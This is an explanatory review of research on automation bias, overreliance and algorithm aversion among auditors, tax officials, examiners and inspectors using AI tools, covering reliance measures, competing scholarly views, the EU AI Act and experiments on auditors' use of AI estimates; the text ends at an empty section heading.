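# Automation Bias and Overreliance Among Auditors, Examiners and Inspectors Using AI Tools

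## The reviewers, their AI tools and how reliance is measured

Automation bias is relying on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Much of the early research on it concerned people who monitor machines, such as pilots. It is a particular problem for financial auditors, tax officials, bank examiners, patent examiners and safety inspectors, because their job is to catch other people's errors and they increasingly start from a finding, score or search result produced by an AI system. Reviewers who give this output too much weight let its errors through, while those who give it too little dismiss correct warnings and spend hours redoing sound work. Researchers disagree about which happens more often, partly because they measure reliance in several ways that may give different results.

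### What reviewers decide and what AI supplies

Financial auditors decide whether a company's accounts contain errors large enough to mislead the people who use them, and propose adjustments where they do. Many of the figures have to be estimated, such as the losses a bank should expect on its loans, and an AI tool can supply an estimate to compare with management's. Tax officials decide which returns to examine and then whether the taxpayer owes more. They typically use a risk score, a number a model assigns to a case to indicate how likely it is to involve error, fraud or danger. Safety inspectors choose sites similarly, often from a ranked list, and then judge what they find there.

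Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious in light of earlier publications, and AI search gives them a ranked list of those publications. Bank examiners judge whether a bank is sound and well run. They may use supervisory technology, which is software that helps financial supervisors analyse the firms they oversee. This software can raise a warning or, if it includes a language model, draft the finding.

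These forms of output allow different mistakes. An auditor can compromise by moving part of the way towards an estimate, but has to accept, reject or edit a draft finding. Scores and rankings affect the review earlier, by influencing which cases a reviewer sees. If a tax return with a low score never reaches an official, nobody decides whether to accept the score, and a mistake in it goes undetected unless the office also examines some low-scoring returns.

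### Errors, reliance and aversion

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on some of the early laboratory experiments, distinguishes two errors that automation bias can produce. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated finding despite available evidence against it. For example, an auditor might write off a debt on the tool's recommendation although the bank statement in the file shows that the customer has paid. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when an inspector walks past a blocked fire exit because the software listed only electrical faults for that site.

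A reviewer can show automation bias even when the answer is right, because the bias lies in how the reviewer works. For example, a patent examiner who grants a patent without looking further because the AI search found nothing close shows automation bias even if no earlier publication exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define the bias similarly in the *International AI Safety Report*, as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. They say the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

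Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. A tax official overrelies by disallowing a genuine deduction because the model marked it as suspect. Underreliance means rejecting or discounting output that is right, as when a bank examiner dismisses a correct warning about a lender's shrinking cash. Both terms describe behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust separately, as a state of mind that may or may not lead to reliance. An examiner who distrusts a tool but accepts its wrong finding because there is no time to check it has still overrelied on it.

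Overreliance is also broader than commission error, because it includes accepting wrong output that nothing in the file contradicts. This affects what one can fairly expect of a reviewer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all errors were random and undetectable, a reviewer interested only in accuracy should always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the reviewer on average, and never if it is less accurate. Case-by-case review can help only where the evidence gives a careful person some way to tell right output from wrong.

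Algorithm aversion needs a comparison between two sources. It means discounting advice more when it comes from a computer than when the same advice comes from a person. An auditor shows it by moving halfway towards a valuation specialist's figure but only a quarter of the way towards the identical figure from an AI tool. (Whether real auditors do this is a question for experiments on auditors.)

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the phrase "algorithm aversion" in a study of forecasting, where people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even over a human forecaster who did worse. Participants who had not seen it err chose the algorithm more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that later writers have cited the study as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which is a much broader claim.

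### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers have a measure that comes from studies of how people take advice from one another. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

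Suppose an auditor first proposes a $2m adjustment to a bank's loan-loss reserve, then sees an AI estimate of $10m and settles on $4m. The auditor has moved $2m out of a possible $8m, so the weight is 2/8, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the auditor adopted it outright.

The number measures only how far the auditor moved toward the advice. If the reserve needs another $10m, the auditor has discounted good advice and the adjustment is still $6m too small. If $2m was right, the same 0.25 means the auditor has moved $2m away from a correct judgement because of a bad estimate. No single weight is right in every case. Logg, Minson and Moore cite earlier research on advice from a single person picked at random, where splitting the difference (a weight of 0.5) is generally the most accurate policy but people move only 30 to 35% of the way. An AI tool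 far more accurate than the reviewer would warrant a weight above 0.5, and a poor one would warrant less.

The average also depends on how researchers calculate it. If an auditor starts at $2m and sees advice of $10m, moving to $11m gives a weight of 1.125 and moving to $1m gives −0.125. Logg and her co-authors, like others before them, count these as 1 and 0. Weights can be even more extreme when the first estimate is already close to the advice. Someone who starts at $9.9m, sees $10m and ends at $10.1m gets a weight of 2 for a trivial revision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops small gaps from one of its summaries. Its pooled estimate fits one weight to all rounds together, so large gaps have the most influence. Before any limits on the result, a gap of eight units counts 64 times as much as a gap of one.

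Measured reliance also depends on whether the average includes people who ignore the advice altogether, so two papers could report different figures for the same behaviour. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), the average weight given to the advice was 0.51 among participants who revised their portfolios and 0.41 when the 77 who revised nothing were counted as zeros.

### The same advice under two labels

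People discount advice from almost everyone, so a low weight of advice does not prove algorithm aversion. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers give two groups the same advice and vary only its stated source.

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same figure, 163 pounds. Some participants read that it was the average guess of other people, and the rest read that an algorithm had computed it. The average weight of advice was 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithm label. Logg and colleagues called this greater reliance on the algorithm "algorithm appreciation", the opposite of algorithm aversion. They also found it when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.21 for the human label against 0.37 for the algorithm label) and when they predicted romantic attraction (0.26 against 0.38).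 They asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected aversion.

The photograph experiment also shows that two measures from one study can suggest opposite problems. The stranger's true weight was 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect and nearly everyone would have done best to adopt it. Participants in both groups moved less than halfway toward it. Those who saw the algorithm label therefore underrelied on the advice, even though they relied on it more than those who were told it came from other people. A reader who saw only the label comparison might worry about excessive deference to machines rather than the stubbornness suggested by the 0.45.

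### Acceptance rates for right and wrong output

Neither of these methods shows by itself whether people can tell good output from bad. To measure that, researchers need to know the correct answer in each case and count acceptance of right and wrong output separately. The more common measures do not separate the two. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found eight that reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight that reported how often people switched to its answer. Both figures rise when people follow the AI's advice, whether it is good or bad.

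Schemmer, Kühl and their co-authors also require the person to make a first decision without the AI. Suppose an auditor and a tool both treat a fraudulent invoice as genuine. The final decision is wrong, but the auditor might have passed the invoice even without the tool. Some researchers count that case as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it and look only at cases where the person and the AI at first disagree. They separately measure how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who started out right keep their decision despite wrong advice.

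In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Participants who saw the advice without any explanation switched to correct advice in 29.59% of the cases where it would have helped them, and resisted wrong advice in 71.87% of the cases where it would have hurt. They therefore followed about 28% of the wrong advice, almost the same rate as for correct advice, so the researchers seem too generous in concluding that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. These participants mostly kept their own answers whatever the AI advised, and their accuracy fell from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, followed 38.87% of the helpful corrections and about 31%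 of the wrong advice, so they did distinguish somewhat between the two. For similar reasons, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the probability that a person follows the AI from the person's ability to tell one situation from another.

A combined score can also hide the fact that people are no better at catching the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

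Reliance rates also depend on which cases are in the denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the correct answer, and that teams missed 3.9% of the chances for it to help them. The 1.7% can't be compared with the 28% from the hotel reviews, because Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where a correct first answer was followed by wrong advice from the AI.

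This research is hard to apply to working reviewers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that in many real decisions people don't make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, and that asking them to may anchor them to their initial answer. A tax official who opens a file and sees the risk score at the top, for example, has no first estimate to compare. Counting acceptances and rejections works poorly for AI-drafted findings, because an examiner may keep the conclusion, cut a paragraph and rewrite the reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version and whether people open the sources behind it. Also, in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, who lack a reviewer's training and duties.

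### Aversion and overreliance in the same group

A group can be averse to AI and overreliant on it at once, because the label comparison measures reliance on AI relative to another source, while acceptance rates compare decisions with the correct answers. Suppose an audit firm gives its staff a batch of draft findings, ten of which are wrong. Half the staff believe a colleague wrote the drafts, and they accept nine of the ten wrong findings. The other half believe an AI tool wrote them, and they accept seven. The second group shows algorithm aversion, because the label led it to discount the same findings more, but it still accepted 70% of the errors. Telling these auditors to trust the tool more would remove the aversion and might well make the overreliance worse.

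### A hundred findings, 95 of them right

Neither a high acceptance rate nor high accuracy shows whether reviewers rely too much on an AI tool. Suppose the tool produces 100 findings, 95 of them correct, and each calls for a yes-or-no decision. A reviewer who accepts them all makes 95 correct decisions because, as Schoeffer and colleagues show, accepting everything always gives the same accuracy as the AI. Most offices would consider 95% accuracy good work, but the reviewer has caught none of the five errors, and the office would have made the same 100 decisions without a reviewer.

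Other reviewers might treat the same batch differently by using the override, a decision to depart from what the tool recommends:

| What the reviewer does | Right findings accepted (of 95) | Wrong findings caught (of 5) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Overrides five at random (average result) | 90.25 | 0.25 | 90.5 |
| Overrides ten, four of them wrong findings | 89 | 4 | 93 |
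| Overrides exactly the five wrong findings | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The reviewer who overrides five at random and the one who overrides exactly the five wrong findings both accept 95 of the 100, so their acceptance rates are identical. One is guessing and the other is perfect. With 95 acceptances the final accuracy can lie anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on which five findings the reviewer rejects. Frequent acceptance is what one should expect from a good reviewer with a good tool. It becomes overreliance only in the cases where the accepted finding is wrong. (Schoeffer and colleagues themselves use the word more loosely, for accepting a larger share of the output than the share that is right.)

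The reviewer who overrides ten findings catches four of the five errors but also rejects six correct findings, and so scores two points below a reviewer who accepts everything. Whether that is a worse result depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a wrong finding means accusing an honest taxpayer of fraud, and a mistaken override means that a small underpayment goes uncollected, catching four false accusations is probably worth six mistaken overrides. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. It also penalises frequent overrides. With a tool that is 95% accurate, a reviewer who overrides more than ten findings in 100 will always score below the tool, because at most five of those overrides can be correct. An office that ranks its staff by overall accuracy therefore gives them a reason to accept the tool's findings.

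The rate that matters for a check is the share of wrong findings that the reviewer catches. This batch has five wrong findings, so one more catch raises the rate by 20 percentage points. In daily work nobody knows which five findings are wrong, so researchers plant mistakes in the AI output, known as seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers find.

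## Three views of what goes wrong when reviewers use AI

Researchers and regulators who worry about AI-assisted review disagree about how it goes wrong. Psychologists who study automation and several regulators think reviewers defer to the tool too much. Some forecasting researchers think people, especially experienced ones, defer too little, and that ignoring a better predictor is the worse mistake. Some legal and policy scholars emphasize the workplace, arguing that workload, penalties and job design determine whether anyone can check the tool at all. Some people hold parts of all three views.

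### Reviewers defer too much

An auditor can accept an AI finding with one click, but testing it means opening the contract, tracing the payment and perhaps writing to the customer. If the tool is right 95 times in 100, nearly every check confirms the finding, and after a few months most people will check less. Without a check, the rare wrong finding looks like all the others. Reviewers don't have to be lazy for this to happen, since people usually check a source less once it has proved reliable. A more accurate tool may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

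The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier developed this explanation in laboratory work on automated aids. In a 1999 experiment with Mark Burdick, they had volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

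According to Bengio and colleagues, automation bias can arise when people overlook signs that something is wrong or consider the system a better judge than themselves. They also report that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. In one randomised experiment they cite, 2,784 participants annotated data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Relying on AI may also erode the skills needed to check it. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

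The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has the same worry. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. George Botic, who became its acting chair in 2025, has used the psychologists' term. CFO Brew's *George Botic named acting PCAOB chair* (2025) quotes him warning railway accountants that auditing could become "an exercise of blind acceptance of AI outputs". In a speech that December, *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch*, he said that AI could improve audits, for instance by examining every transaction instead of only a sample, but might weaken auditors' judgement and their professional scepticism, the habit of questioning what a client tells them. He noted that junior auditors are often the only people in their firm who look at certain important documents. If a junior accepts an AI summary instead, perhaps nobody at the firm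 reads the original.

Botic gives little evidence for his warning. In December he cited an MIT study of people writing essays and a 2023 article about auditing blockchains. He cited the blockchain article again when discussing overreliance in a later speech, *In the Arena*. Experiments on auditors using AI estimates are a better test of his claim.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. The article covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, those whose use the Act treats as a serious threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, and disregard or override that output.

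The duty does not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged.

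Many reviewers' tools may fall outside Article 14. Annex III does not list financial auditing or patent searching, and under the Act's recitals, AI used by tax authorities in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, on the assumption that awareness helps, but nobody has to show that aware overseers catch more errors.

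### Reviewers defer too little

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) begins with evidence that formulas do better than experts in many forecasting tasks. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found that algorithms outperformed people. A later analysis of 136 studies on predictions of health and behaviour found that algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average and that people rarely did better. If risk scores have a similar advantage, a reviewer who overrides one without good reason usually makes the decision worse.

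Suppose a tax office can examine 1,000 returns a year. The returns a model chooses would turn up 400 underpayments, and the returns officials choose would turn up 300. If the officials replace a random half of the model's choices with their own, they will find about 350. The office will probably never learn that it found 50 fewer underpayments than the model's choices would have, because nobody examines the returns the officials dropped. By contrast, a wrong AI finding that a reviewer accepts may be discovered on appeal and attributed to the tool. This may be one reason regulators warn much more about reviewers deferring to AI than about reviewers wrongly overriding it.

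Dietvorst and his co-authors explain why people reject a better predictor with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives late. Most drivers would forgive themselves for the bad guess, but many would stop trusting a satnav that had made the same one. The researchers tested this idea in five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same data. Participants were shown how the model had performed on 15 applicants, how they themselves had performed, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

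The aversion appeared even among people who had seen the model beat the human forecasts. This is worrying for offices that use AI in review, because reviewers look for mistakes all day and will see more of the tool's errors than almost anyone. The paper also cites a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people with expertise in the subject relied less on an algorithm and did worse as a result. Other research it cites found that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person, so an experienced examiner may lose standing by following the score.

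The five studies give weaker support for a claim about experienced reviewers. The participants were mostly students and online workers. They had to choose one source for all ten forecasts, so they could not follow the model in general and overrule it in the one case where it was clearly wrong, as a reviewer is expected to do. The model also had the same information as the participants. An auditor who has a bank statement that the tool has never processed is in a much better position to disagree with the tool. The label experiments by Logg and colleagues also showed that aversion is not the normal starting point.

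Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, find that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This gives human reviewers another use, since their power to adjust the output makes it acceptable. However, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research by Sele and Chugunova suggesting that keeping a person in the process increases the use of AI but may lower the accuracy of the decisions.

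### The workplace decides

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. They follow incorrect output and override correct output, and the evidence does not show that they can reliably tell the two apart.

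The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight does not work, a rule requiring it gives no real protection, but the rule still reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to defend. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision, even though that official had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

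Green uses the laboratory findings on automation bias as evidence, but he disagrees with many regulators about the remedy. He thinks that telling reviewers to be vigilant doesn't address the more basic question of whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show empirical support for the kind of human oversight it plans. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval.

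Working conditions are also part of the problem. Green noted that the people who check automated bans on Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Spatola (2026) gives such conditions more weight in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, arguing that deference is a rational response to the job when time is short, managers set productivity targets and superiors approve of following the system. An official who questions a score spends time and risks a conflict, and may gain nothing even if the score was wrong. Spatola calls the result "procedural theater" because a person is present but has no practical means of stopping an error. His own research also found a psychological effect. People who had received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and later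 missed even obvious errors.

Green's argument is most persuasive where a government adds a person to a process to make an algorithm acceptable. It fits auditors and safety inspectors less well, because they were checking other people's work long before the software arrived, and their offices could hardly drop the human and keep only the tool. For them, it is more useful to ask what the office took away when it introduced the tool. If the office halved the hours for each file because the AI had "already looked", the reviewer has to meet the same legal responsibility in half the time.

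Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from similar evidence but is more hopeful about human oversight. He agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. But democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and he proposes principles for doing the same with people who oversee AI. His proposal partly answers Green, since an unreliable reviewer can still be useful if someone else checks their work. Laux thereby also concedes Green's main point, that naming a human overseer is not a safeguard in itself.

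Even Botic, who warns about auditors' psychology, recommends changing their working conditions. In the December speech he urged firms to schedule enough staff time, and to support a team that needs more even if the audit report is late. In *In the Arena* he listed unrealistic time budgets as a sign of a culture that harms audit quality. He insisted that the auditor remains accountable however the technology develops. An auditor without enough time would then be in the position Green describes, accountable for output they had no chance to check.

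Working conditions cannot be the whole explanation, though. Skitka and Mosier's volunteers had no production quota or manager, and still followed the aid when it was wrong. Those who blame working conditions can reply that the volunteers also had little reason to care, whereas a professional may lose a licence over a bad decision.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

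Two of these views disagree about how much weight reviewers give AI. Psychologists who study automation predict that reviewers will move most of the way to an AI estimate and follow most AI rankings. Dietvorst and his co-authors predict that reviewers will move less than the tool's accuracy warrants, particularly after seeing it fail. Settling this requires experiments on auditors and records of what inspectors did with real rankings, as in Boston's restaurant inspections, rather than studies of students forecasting grades.

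Reviewers can give the AI's advice little weight and still miss its errors. People who fear overreliance expect reviewers to miss errors even when the evidence of them is in the file. People who fear underreliance can accept reviewers catching a fairly small share of errors if the alternative is that they often override the AI when it is right.

**Does psychology or the workplace explain the failures?** The cleanest test would keep the same reviewers and tool and change only the time, the quota or the penalty for a mistake. If reviewers then caught many more errors, the result would support Green and Spatola's view. If they still missed most errors despite ample time and good reason to care, it would support Skitka and Mosier's. The annotation experiment can support either view, because the effort a correction takes affects people's judgement, but an employer often decides how much effort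 that is.

**Do single lapses add up to a failure of oversight?** When a reviewer misses a wrong finding, a second reviewer or an appeal may still correct it. Green thinks the problem is more serious because the reviewer's presence helps a bad tool get adopted, so a lapse that looks minor in one file may recur in every file the tool handles. Whether he is right depends largely on whether the later checks are independent of the tool.

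## How much weight auditors give to AI estimates

Experiments on practising auditors suggest that they rely on AI less than Botic's warning about "blind acceptance" implies. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that a client's estimate was wrong. Auditors who thought the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who thought it came from a human specialist, particularly when the client's estimate used data that looked objective. This algorithm aversion benefits the client by leaving more of its original figure in place.

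### The loan-loss experiment

A bank keeps an allowance for the loans it expects to go bad. Adding to the allowance reduces profit, so managers who want to report higher earnings have a reason to keep it small. Auditors have to judge whether the allowance is reasonable, but they can rarely prove it wrong because nobody yet knows which borrowers will default.

The figures here come from the working-paper version of *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of about four years' experience. Each played the auditor in charge at a fictional firm, Clark & Miller, auditing a fictional client, Heartland National Bank. Clark & Miller had graded the bank's loans independently, and its grades implied that the allowance was $28m too small and earnings $28m too high.

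Both sides agreed that the property securing the loans should be valued higher, because prices had risen quickly and many appraisals were out of date, but they disagreed about how much higher. Clark & Miller used three property price indices, while the bank used only the two that gave the highest values. The seniors saw both methods side by side, read that management was confident in its figure and preferred no adjustment, and then proposed their own adjustment.

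The researchers varied the stated source of the loan grades and how the bank had updated its property values. Some seniors read that the firm's in-house valuation group had graded the loans, and others that a proprietary AI system called Amadeus had. The reports and the language about accuracy and reliability were identical. In one version of the bank's method, it applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way. In the other, loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgement, drawing on comparable sales, local trends or conversations with estate agents. Both methods produced the same values.

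When the bank used market data, audit seniors proposed an average adjustment of $19.81m if the evidence came from human specialists and $11.20m if it came from the AI. When the bank relied on its staff's judgement, the averages were $22.13m with the specialists' evidence and $19.94m with the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If we take management's figure as the starting point, $11.20m out of $28m is equivalent to a weight of advice of 0.40, compared with 0.71 for the human specialists. These aren't weights of advice in the strict sense, because nobody made an estimate before seeing the evidence.

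### Why management's figure stands

The seniors had to choose between two competing numbers, and the more convincing they found one, the less weight was left for the other. Commerford and his co-authors expected this trade-off to be steeper when the opposing number came from a machine. Their questionnaire offers some support. Seniors thought better of management's evidence when it used market data, whichever source had contradicted it. With a human specialist on the other side, that good opinion had little effect on the adjustment. With the AI on the other side, it went with a clearly smaller one. (The seniors answered these questions after proposing their adjustments, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.)

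The market data made the bank's estimate look more objective than it was. Management had chosen the indices, and dropping a single index changes the value of the property behind every loan. The method therefore left as much room for bias as the loan officers' judgement did. If Clark & Miller's figure was right and the bank booked what the seniors proposed, earnings would still be overstated by $16.8m when the evidence came from the AI and by $8.2m when it came from the specialists. In practice a partner would review the senior's proposal, so the final adjustment might differ. A manager could help protect an optimistic figure by presenting it with plenty of market data, especially to an audit firm that had replaced its specialists with software.

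It is less clear that the seniors were being irrational. Only 4% had ever worked with AI on an audit, and those in the AI group were more worried about their source's expertise. Some caution about an unfamiliar tool seems sensible even if the firm has approved it. However, the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for these worries. In Gies College of Business' *In AI, we (sort of) trust* (2022), Jenny Ulla, a co-author of the study, says accountants always have to "justify, document, and verify", which is hard to do for an estimate if they cannot see how the system reached it. An auditor might believe the AI and still hesitate to put its number in a file that an inspector may later review.

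The finding that aversion depends on the bank's method is also statistically weak. Of the 199 experienced seniors who completed the case, the researchers excluded 29 who later misidentified either the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With those 29 included, the finding is no longer statistically significant. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, rises from 0.02 to 0.16, and both figures come from a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. Researchers often exclude inattentive participants, but these seniors failed the check after reading different versions of the case, so the remaining groups may no longer be strictly comparable. The broader finding that seniors gave the AI less weight seems more reliable.

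### How much the specialist explains

If auditors discount AI partly because they can't see its reasoning, a fuller explanation should make them discount it less. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested this on 98 audit managers with about seven years of experience. In the experiment, the client was an insurer that had set aside $560m for claims, while the audit firm's specialist, human or AI, estimated $588m. Management expected travel after the pandemic to stay 16% below its historical level. The specialist expected it to stay only 10% below, which would mean more accidents and more claims. Some managers received a brief memo on the specialist's method, and others received the same memo plus a section on the specific factors behind the travel forecast.

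The gap between client and specialist was again $28m, so the results can sit beside those of the loan-loss experiment:

| Case | Average adjustment, human specialist | Average adjustment, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loans, management used market data | $19.81m (71% of the gap) | $11.20m (40%) |
| Bank loans, management used staff judgement | $22.13m (79%) | $19.94m (71%) |
| Insurance claims, brief memo | $19.20m (69%) | $12.76m (46%) |
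| Insurance claims, detailed memo | $15.74m (56%) | $16.66m (60%) |

With the brief memo, the managers discounted the AI much as the seniors had. With the detailed memo, the difference between the AI and the human disappeared, but only about half of that change came from managers relying more on the AI, and the rest came from them relying less on the human. The average adjustment across both sources hardly changed, at $16.0m with the brief memo and $16.2m with the detailed one.

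Commerford and Holman think auditors who have little detail use the source as a shortcut, trusting a human expert and doubting a machine, while those who have more detail judge the evidence itself. If so, the managers who read the brief memo trusted the human specialist too much, and some apparent aversion to AI may be deference to people. Commerford and Holman cite earlier research in which auditors sometimes accepted specialists' conclusions at face value and sometimes ignored their work. The weight auditors give a human specialist is therefore a poor guide to how much weight they should give an AI.

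The evidence for the shortcut explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference between human and AI. On one-sided tests, the rise in reliance on the AI had a p-value of 0.10 and the fall in reliance on the human had a p-value of 0.13, so either could be due to chance. The difference between human and AI under the brief memo had a p-value of 0.02.

### How the firm describes the system

Auditors also respond to what their firm tells them about an AI system, even when its estimate stays the same. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, asked 100 auditors to review an energy company's patent on drilling technology. The company had already written $13.2m off the patent's value, and the estimate from the audit firm's software implied that the company should write off another $10.5m. Some auditors read that the software used learning algorithms, which adapt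 and improve over time, while others read that its algorithms were fixed.

The patent's value depended partly on the future price of natural gas. Half of the cases showed volatile, diverging price forecasts, and the other half showed steady forecasts with the same yearly averages. With volatile forecasts, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59m when the software could learn and $4.97m when it could not. With steady forecasts, the averages were $5.74m and $6.73m, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that auditors preferred learning software under uncertainty was borderline, with a one-sided p-value of 0.06.

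A second experiment, with 145 business graduates recruited online, gave a similar result. The graduates first estimated the patent's value themselves, so the researchers could calculate a weight of advice. With volatile forecasts, the average weight was 0.75 for the learning software and 0.63 for the fixed software. With steady forecasts, it was 0.62 and 0.64.

These weights are high, given that the advice contained no information about the patent. To keep the percentage gap between estimate and advice the same for everyone, the researchers set the software's figure 20% below whatever the participant had just entered. Someone who valued the patent at $50m saw $40m, and someone who valued it at $10m saw $8m. Participants still moved about two-thirds of the way towards the advice, which is further than those in the photograph experiment moved towards nearly perfect advice. The graduates had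 read that their company approved of the software and reviewed its models, so they had no reason to suspect the number. But their trust depended on that description, which would have been just as persuasive if the software had been bad.

The published version of the study appeared in *The Accounting Review*. *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies College of Business, 2025), an article about the study, quotes Ulla as saying that how a firm describes its system can significantly influence how far people rely on it. Ulla and Commerford see this as a way for firms to get more from their investment. It also means that a firm could raise its auditors' reliance by rewriting the user guide, without making any estimate more accurate. Because every participant received advice from software, the study can't show whether they would have trusted a person more.

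Firms could also give auditors some control over the AI, as Dietvorst and his co-authors did with their forecasters. In *Control Issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) studied how providing input to an AI system affects auditors' reliance on it. Other researchers have studied the auditor's state of mind, including in the self-affirmation work that Moone (2026) describes in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*. All of these approaches treat low reliance as the problem.

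### Whether the client will accept an AI's number

An auditor who proposes an adjustment still has to persuade the client to make it. In the loan-loss experiment, seniors in the AI group thought management was less likely to give way to their evidence than seniors in the human group did. That belief could be a practical reason to propose smaller adjustments, although controlling for it did not change the results.

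Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie studied the same situation from the client's side. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes their study. They asked 115 financial executives, 62% of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers, to settle the value of a fictitious company's patent. The executives had a starting valuation and a different one from the auditor. Some read that the company used human specialists for its own valuations, and others read that it used AI. In each group, the auditor's figure came either from a person or from the audit firm's AI system. The executives rated how reasonable the auditor's figure was from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured how far the executives moved towards it.

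Executives whose imaginary company used human specialists found the auditor's AI about as reasonable as a human auditor. Executives whose company used AI rated the auditor's AI as more reasonable than a human, and they settled on values nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when it came from AI, a difference of $1,045,391 on the patent. The seniors may therefore be too pessimistic about persuading clients, and increasingly so as more companies use AI for their own accounts.

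The 115 participants were split into four groups of only about 29 each, so the exact size of the gap is very uncertain. The finding also suggests a risk that the Wisconsin article does not discuss. If executives whose companies use AI find the auditor's AI more persuasive, they may object less often to its figures, including the wrong ones. A finance director often knows the business better than the auditor does, and may be the person best placed to object if the AI has misunderstood something.

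### Discounting good advice and catching bad advice

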